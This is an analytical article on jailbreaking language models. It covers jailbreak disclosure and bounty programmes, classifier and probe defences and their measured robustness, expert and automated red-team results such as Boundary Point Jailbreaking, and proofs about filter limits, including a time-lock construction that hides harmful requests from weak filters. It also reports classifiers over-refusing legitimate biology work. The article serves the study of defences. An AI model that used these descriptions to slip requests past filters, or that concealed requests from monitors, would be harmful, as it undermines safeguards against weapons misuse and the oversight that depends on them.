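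The vendor of a hosted model can respond within days or weeks, though often only with a partial fix. An open-weight model is closer to the biological case, because nobody can update all the copies. Some answers, such as a recipe for a pathogen, also stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them.

### Secrecy as one layer

Secrecy can still slow attackers down. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a wiki article, gives the example of the German Enigma machine. British codebreakers did not at first know how the keyboard connected to the rotors, which was one more obstacle, but they went on to read Enigma messages.

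Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks as less severe when they are kept secret. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. This reasonably describes the immediate danger, but somebody else may find the same technique a week later.

A company can use secrecy without depending on it by giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards and measuring how well they hold. If they hold well enough, the company can then keep the details private and treat any extra delay to attackers as a bonus. Testing only with outsiders who know nothing about the safeguards would be a mistake, because real attackers may learn the details.

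### Reporting and publishing jailbreaks

Some companies pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get the model to answer all five of its biology questions in a fresh conversation without setting off moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and gives accepted testers free use of the company's latest model and classifiers.

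Researchers can earn more by reporting ordinary software flaws than by reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI's security programme now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. If Park and Park are right about incentives, low rewards will lead some honest researchers to work on other problems.

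Both companies make participants in the biology programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's covers details of its classifiers and any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper say it is unclear whether a tester who signs may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI has accepted or why.

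Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, although it does not pay. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company is more open about cyber because of the pressure it came under when the government suspended Fable 5. Another, better reason for the difference may be that dangerous biological information stays dangerous for longer than most software flaws. That would justify strict secrecy about the answers a jailbreak produced, but it does not explain why a tester should need permission to say in general terms that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

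At many other companies, researchers have nowhere suitable to send a report. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

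Publishing a jailbreak pressures the developer to fix it, warns other companies and lets researchers study the weakness. It also lets anyone use the technique to misuse the model until the developer fixes it. The danger is smaller for an open-weight model, because users can already remove its refusals, but the same prompt may work on hosted models.

How long researchers should wait before publishing a jailbreak technique depends partly on how quickly companies can respond. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A delay of a few months should usually be enough if they are right, but publishing the full technique could remain dangerous for much longer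 if Google is right.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed bounty programmes in 2025. They warned that sorting through reports could take considerable work and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left open how public the programmes should be.

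Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements should cover only full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set deadline, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Companies could also publish how many serious jailbreaks they have received and how long each took to fix. This would help the public judge the companies while giving attackers very little useful information.

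In the longer term, the two authors want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company at once. Software has had a similar body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors agree on fixes and publication dates. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's process. The tool is still at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to take part.

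## How hard current models are to jailbreak

Developers have put a lot of effort into preventing misuse in a few subjects, above all biological weapons. Skilled testers now need hours or days to jailbreak the best-protected hosted models on those subjects, up from minutes. Jailbreaking is still quick on many other subjects.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Much of the improvement comes from classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how the company turns a constitution, a set of written rules about what to block, into training data for them. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons.

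A language model writes a very large number of requests and answers that illustrate the rules. This data is called synthetic because no user sent it. Researchers also produce altered versions of the examples so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording. Training on a large pool of harmless text keeps it from flagging every mention of chemistry. When a new threat appears, staff can add a rule and generate examples for it without waiting for real attacks.

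The first system used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, which means they stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Participants in a bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak.

The system raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse about four more harmless queries in every thousand.

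### The second generation

Further testing showed that the first system could miss harm that was visible only when the question and answer were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried an exchange classifier, which reads each answer alongside its question. This worked better but used 50 per cent more computation than the old pair of classifiers.

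To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens everything, passing anything suspicious to a more accurate second classifier. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The system smooths this score over successive words so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion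 for a small separate classifier.

Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, where the system combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's and flagged about 50 for refusal. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, and defence in depth depends on layers that fail in different ways.

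Participants in a bounty programme tested each design by looking for a single technique that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A technique that produced more than five harmful answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

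| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real queries refused | Computing cost, first generation = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the tests | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

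The clearest gain is that the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the computing that the model needs. The improvement in false positives depends on which earlier system it is compared with. Anthropic describes a fall of 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent with the original 2025 system to 0.05 per cent. But the version of that system that the researchers rebuilt for these tests refused only 0.073 per cent of queries, and both intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one.

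The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it may look in the table, because the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If the discoveries were independent and the final system were no better than the first, testers would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between tests.

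Other results support the same conclusion. Four techniques got the first-generation system to give harmful answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One technique did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody did so against the final system in about 1,700 hours of combined effort.

### The price of the safety margin

A refusal rate of one query in 2,000 is an average over everyone who uses Claude, most of whom never ask about pathogens. Biologists are likely to get far more refusals, and the burden on them grows when a company widens its safety margin, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

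Because harmful requests are rare, nearly all the additional requests that a stricter classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose people send a model a million questions about biology, and 100 of them come from someone who intends harm. A strict classifier might catch 99 of the 100 but also block 50,000 harmless questions. A looser one might catch 90 and block 7,500. The strict classifier would stop nine more harmful requests but block 42,500 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if answering one of the nine would help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a minor piece of malware.

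Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked public health researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. How much security the company gave up depends on how closely an attacker's disguised requests resemble the questions the classifiers now let through, so the size of the cut does not show it.

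### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the time its experts need to jailbreak a model as a rough measure of resistance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, its red-team lead, Xander Davies, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold difference and specifies that the improvement applies to certain categories of malicious request.

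The comparison probably overstates the change somewhat. The team used an already public technique against the older model, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. It is still progress that a public technique no longer works, though the team had broken every system it tested.

Protection varied greatly by subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. This helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while users post harmful answers from the same model online. Protection also varied by developer. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours.

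Davies found little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent. Some researchers had hoped they would, because more intelligent models would understand what the user was trying to do. In a competition the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly more robust. The large gains came from companies that had invested in classifiers or in extra training against jailbreaks.

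### Has anyone fully broken the Fable models?

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies's 9 June 2026 post about the Institute's work on Fable 5, which came out that day. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. The Institute called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak.

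Three days later, Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Both can be true, because a technique that sometimes works for several steps may not unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. But that total covers many testers, and one expert team had made considerable progress in about three days.

Other claims are harder to judge. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders could not check a July claim of a universal jailbreak because the details were withheld. As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor a government tester appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of any Fable model.

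However, testers have found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's other safeguards. Anthropic says the British and American government testing bodies it worked with used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of its second-generation classifiers. By May its own researchers had reported one that worked against the classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this automated attack, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, with 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the requests got past the classifier, depending on the model. The sample is small, but results this high leave little doubt that the attack worked.

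Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, so most outsiders have had less than a month to look for weaknesses in it. Gray Swan's low success rate per attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not show how long an expert would need to find a technique that works reliably.

### Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak

Safeguards can also become weaker between versions. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports automated attacks on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco ran two kinds of attack on all three models, one that adapts to the model's replies and one that makes a single attempt, with 15,652 attempts per model in total. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

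| Model | Success rate over all attempts | Attempts that got any reply | Adaptive attack, success when the model replied | Single attempt, success when the model replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 56.1% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 76.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst overall. Fable 5 did best, partly because it returned nothing to 44 per cent of the attempts. When it did reply, the adaptive attack worked about as often as it did on Opus 4.8. A model with a wide safety margin will tend to do well on this kind of test, even if it is no harder to manipulate once it starts answering. Empty replies do not explain the results for single attempts, though, because Fable 5 was much more resistant than either of the others even when it replied.

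Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so the attacker may account for some of the difference. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must agree. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 comes out slightly worse. Fable 5 comes first regardless of how many must agree.

The requests covered a wide range of harms, including hate speech, fraud and copyright infringement, whereas Fable's classifiers mainly cover cybersecurity and biology. In the cybersecurity category, attacks succeeded 0.28 per cent of the time on Fable 5, 1.17 per cent on Fable 5.1 and 9.24 per cent on Opus 4.8. Most of the decline in resistance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was therefore outside the classifiers' main subjects. This fits Davies's finding that resistance is highest where a company has worked on it.

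Older techniques that disguise every request the same way have almost stopped working. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5.

The study also happens to show how little protection open-weight models have. Franco needed models that would not refuse to write the attacks, and used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen with their refusals removed, running on local computers. Davies reported much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can change. The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is not a useful measure for such models, because a user who can edit the weights does not need a jailbreak.

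### How capable a jailbroken model remains

Jailbreaks can make a model less competent, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. The model may have to handle a complicated prompt as well as the question, which makes its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4. The model normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and 49 per cent under the other. If losses were always this large, a jailbroken model would be an unreliable guide to making a weapon.

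Zhu and colleagues found that the tax shrinks as models improve. They tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of varying ability. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the best way to ask.

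On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, using its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7 per cent. A model that normally gets 80 questions out of 100 right would get about 54 right after the larger loss and about 74 after the smaller one. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

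These averages include many jailbreaks that no sensible attacker would choose. Most of the 28 got almost nothing past the current classifiers, and some of those that did get through reduced the model's performance by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 per cent.

The tax was larger for tasks that require more reasoning. The average loss across all the models was 21.8 per cent on the benchmark that demanded the most reasoning and 12 per cent on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary trial, a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent lost 40 per cent. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from helping someone through months of laboratory work, where errors can build up. Even so, the researchers advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

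### Whether the answers give real help

In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco reported getting information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Constantin gives success rates as high as 88 per cent. The British experts needed hours, but the tests may have defined success differently. Getting a single answer that contains some forbidden information is much easier than getting detailed answers to eight questions with one technique.

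A success rate does not measure uplift either, because it involves no comparison with textbooks, search engines or other tools. Constantin also reports that biology experts judged some chatbot responses "dangerously accurate". Accuracy is a reason for concern, but it does not by itself show uplift, since a textbook can be accurate too.

Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, so Anthropic's tests of it give a better idea of how much a complete jailbreak of Fable might help a user. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used Mythos on demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people who worked on a task involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13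 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

However, no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical details mattered. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5.2 could therefore save an attacker a lot of research time without necessarily producing a workable plan.

### What failed attacks can show

The results of jailbreak tests depend on who is trying. In Anthropic's bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak of the version with two classifiers in sequence, despite 569,000 queries. Experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty had correctly measured how hard the system was for its participants to break, but the system was already vulnerable to universal jailbreaks they hadn't found.

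Testers who can examine a model before its release have more time to find problems while the developer can still fix them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the AI Security Institute did not get this early access to the model behind Fable 5.1. If so, a lack of reported problems from the Institute would be weaker evidence of security for that version than for earlier ones.

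Measurements of how long experts take to jailbreak a model also go out of date. Davies said that the Institute's attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders had made progress, and expected this to continue wherever determined people keep trying.

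## Proofs that no filter can be perfect, and what they leave open

Testing cannot show that a model has no jailbreaks, so several researchers have tried to prove mathematically what any filter could achieve. A filter here means a separate program, such as a classifier, that decides which requests or answers to let through. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, and public accounts of two of them greatly overstate what the proofs show.

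### When the filter is weaker than the model

Companies usually give a filter much less computing power than the model it protects, because running two large models on every request would be slow and expensive. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no such filter can work. They published the final version at a 2026 conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

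The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long series of steps to solve it. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors don't help.

A toy puzzle uses the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77. The solver must start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker, who knows the two primes, can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ to get the same answer, 16. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody can feasibly recover them from their product. Cryptographers believe that a solver without the primes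 has no shortcut, but they have not proved it.

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes from a class that Gluch taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give a precise statement of the theorem. Let *G* be a program that writes ordinary, harmless prompts. Let *M* be a model that needs about *t* steps to produce each token, and let *m* be a harmful request that *M* would answer. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there are also a prompt writer *G*′ and a model *M*′ such that:

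- *M*′ responds to a prompt from *G*′(*m*) almost exactly as *M* would respond to *m*;
- *M*′ responds to nearly all prompts from *G* just as *M* would;
- no filter that takes far fewer than *t*^ε steps can tell prompts from *G*′(*m*) and prompts from *G* apart much better than by guessing.

The constant ε lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the puzzle. If ε were one half and *t* were a trillion, the theorem would rule out filters that take far fewer than a million steps.

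In the proof, *G*′ encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits. *G*′ uses this string to make the random choices that any program needs to write varied text, so its prompts read like any others from *G*. *M*′ works backwards from the prompt to the string, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A fast filter can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't tell the string from real randomness.

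A filter that cannot tell two kinds of prompt apart must accept both at almost the same rate. If it accepts 99 per cent of ordinary prompts, it will also accept about 99 per cent of the disguised ones, and to block half of the disguised ones it would have to block about half of the ordinary ones. The theorem therefore applies only to filters that accept most of what *G* generates, since a filter that rejected everything would trivially block the disguised prompts too.

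The theorem also requires *G* to produce many different prompts, because a small set has too little randomness to hide a puzzle in. It would not apply to a bank's chatbot that accepted only twelve preset questions.

### How far the theorem applies to real models

The obvious objection is that nobody would build *M*′. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that *M*′ is a new model built around *M*, and that the theorem does not show that an honestly trained model already in use can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* presents the result less carefully, as applying to any system of filters, now or in the future.

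Ball and colleagues concede that *M*′ behaves in a contrived way, but argue that an outsider who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains, so one counterexample is enough. The attack also requires no secret arrangement, since any user could send *M*′ a disguised prompt.

This reply is convincing for a regulator or a customer who has to filter a model made by someone they don't trust. It is less convincing for a company that filters its own model, because the company knows how it trained the model and didn't train it to solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues add that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, and cite a 2016 attack that took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how likely an ordinary model is to behave like *M*′.

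The theorem also does not rule out filters that read the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's second-generation classifiers. *M*′ would have to decrypt a harmful request before answering it, and some trace of the request might then appear in its activations, though nobody has proved that a probe would find it.

A filter could also be as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues set this option aside because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and because somebody would have to make sure the filter was safe. Both reasons depend on the model itself being the threat. In ordinary misuse, the company trusts its model more than the user, and it could have a second copy judge each request before the first one answers. If judging a request takes as much computing as answering it, this would double the computing needed. The theorem doesn't rule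 out such a filter, but Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that attackers might find inputs that fool it too.

Ball and colleagues' theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that a company must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. It rules out filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, but a filter could take more steps than that and still take far fewer than the model. Computing time per request is also only part of the resources a company puts into safety.

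Another possible defence is to refuse anything unclear. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 result by Shafi Goldwasser and others about programs that sort inputs into categories. The program declines to answer if it finds two rules that fit all its training examples equally well but disagree about the new input. Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that the program would rarely decline an ordinary input and rarely give a wrong answer to a hostile one. Their proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to a family simple enough to learn from examples.

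Declining unclear inputs would not stop the attack on *M*′, because a weak filter would rate the disguised prompts as no less clear than ordinary ones. A company could still accept only a short list of approved prompts, as the bank does, but that would remove most of what makes a general chatbot useful.

### Filters that check answers

A separate theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the model's answer. These filters can fail even when they do more computation than the model.

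Ball and colleagues assume a measure of how harmful an answer will turn out to be, which neither the model nor the filter has access to. They prove that for any model *M*, there are a measure of this kind and a model *M*′, about as fast as *M*, whose answers to harmful requests are harmful by that measure. They also prove that no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from harmless ones written by *M*. The harmful content is again inside a time-lock puzzle, but this one takes exponentially longer to solve than *M* takes to run.

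The researchers choose both the measure of harm and the model in this theorem, which makes the result harder to apply to misuse. Someone who asked *M*′ for a poison recipe would have to solve the puzzle before reading the recipe, which could take longer than anyone could wait. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering answers is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics. The theorem therefore applies better to answers with delayed or hidden effects than to plain instructions for making a weapon, which a filter can read as easily as the user can.

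They also prove versions of this result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and for models that share a secret key with the attacker. With a shared key, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails. But a model that shares a key with an attacker has been sabotaged, which is a different problem from a user jailbreaking a model that no one has tampered with.

Ball and colleagues draw from these results the philosophical conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. In a filtered system, the model supplies the intelligence and the filters supply the judgment. They use this conclusion to argue against the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check what other AI agents do. They argue that a Scientist AI much weaker than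 the agent could not reliably block harmful prompts, and that if it were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. One answer is that a system built only to explain might understand an agent's work without being able to do it.

Even if the conclusion is right, moving judgment into the model may not be enough. Refusal training is an attempt to do that, and jailbreaks get past it too.

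### Vassilev's use of Gödel's theorem

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, reaches a broader conclusion by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the rules that restrict an AI system. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in NIST's announcement that "there will always be some prompt that can potentially evade and defeat" whatever defences a developer builds.

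Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, about the lengths of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but any program that prints a typical random string of a million digits must be nearly as long as the string itself. Chaitin showed that any given proof system has a length limit. For any particular string, the system cannot prove that printing it takes a program longer than this limit, although nearly all strings do require one.

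Vassilev (2025), an earlier version of the article, gives the full proof. It supposes a checker that verifies proofs of statements about the prompts a policy blocks, and it runs as follows:

1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy blocks. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n*. For a prompt *x* in Γ, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*".
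3. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in it.
4. Write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. If the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the search program prints that *x* and stops.
5. The search program is short. Apart from some fixed instructions, it contains only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down.
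6. If the search ever stopped, a program shorter than *n* would have printed *x* just after the checker had confirmed that no such program exists. A checker that accepts only true statements will therefore never accept a proof of this one for any *x*.

Suppose the fixed instructions take 10,000 bits and *n* is a million. Writing *n* takes about 20 bits, so the search program is about 10,020 bits long, far less than a million.

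Up to this point the argument is essentially Chaitin's, and it works as long as a program can list the prompts in Γ. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which does not follow. The checker cannot confirm a statement about how long a program must be to print *x*, but that statement has no bearing on whether *x* is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. The proof even takes *x* from Γ, so the policy already blocks it.

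Earlier in the article, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement a checker might have to verify, that *x* is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. A proof that no checker could always confirm this would be a result about filters. The proof instead uses the statement about program length, and does not connect it to the one about adversarial prompts.

The bank's chatbot is a counterexample. It accepts twelve approved questions and blocks every other prompt, so Γ is infinite and easy to list, and all six steps apply. For infinitely many blocked prompts, the checker cannot confirm the statement in step 2, but none of these prompts reaches the model.

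Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so Vassilev adds a version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. In that version, short programs may output every blocked prompt, which would make the statement in step 2 false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker still never confirms the statement. But a checker should not confirm a false statement, so this case doesn't show that it fails to confirm any true ones.

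If the set of prompts is finite and the policy is fixed, a perfect filter exists in principle, because a table could list the right verdict for every prompt. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. Nobody could build it, and Vassilev observes that nobody could test a model on every possible prompt either. This limit on testing is a better reason than the theorem to distrust a claim of perfect robustness.

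As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the proof. Its conclusion may still be true of today's general-purpose chatbots, but the evidence for that comes from expert testers, who have kept finding jailbreaks, rather than from the proof. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and updating the defences, does not depend on the theorem.

### A gatekeeper that blocks what it cannot certify

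A more successful way to prove limits on filters starts from undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to an AI assistant that writes small programs. A gatekeeper reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. The programs must never perform some forbidden action, and the gatekeeper must base its verdicts on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

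Suppose the forbidden action is deleting a company's customer database. A cautious gatekeeper allows a program only if its code contains no delete command. A permissive gatekeeper runs each program for 1,000 steps in a sealed test environment and blocks only those that try to delete the database.

| Program | Is it safe? | Cautious gatekeeper | Permissive gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the day's sales | Yes | Allows | Allows |
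| Deletes the database at once | No | Blocks | Blocks |
| Sorts a list, and contains a delete command that it can never reach | Yes | Blocks | Allows |
| Counts to a million, then deletes the database | No | Blocks | Allows |
| Looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the database if it finds one | Nobody knows | Blocks | Allows |

The cautious gatekeeper blocks every harmful program, but it also blocks the harmless sorting program. The permissive one allows every harmless program, but it also lets through the one that waits. The last program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run would not show whether the program is safe.

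Engineers can improve the cautious gatekeeper by adding a rule for working out which commands a program can reach. It will then certify the sorting program. If someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, it can certify the last program too. But Pérez-Acle proves that no finite set of checkable rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones.

No gatekeeper can certify every safe program, because it would then be possible to solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no method can solve this for every program. Given any program, we can write a second one that runs the first and deletes the database if the first stops. The second program is safe exactly when the first never stops. If the gatekeeper could certify every safe program, we could run the first program while searching for a certificate for the second, and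 eventually either the first program would stop or the certificate would turn up.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a particular gatekeeper will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program therefore cannot certify this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook. Adding rules will let the gatekeeper certify more programs, but it will always miss a safe program about as long as the rulebook.

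In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) extend this kind of result from programs to any text a language model might produce. They assume that the model can produce every finite string and that a policy divides those strings into forbidden and permitted ones. A filter can block all the forbidden strings and pass all the permitted ones if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly classify every string. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a policy is undecidable if it depends on what a program will do when it runs, or on what instructions would lead a perfectly obedient reader to do.

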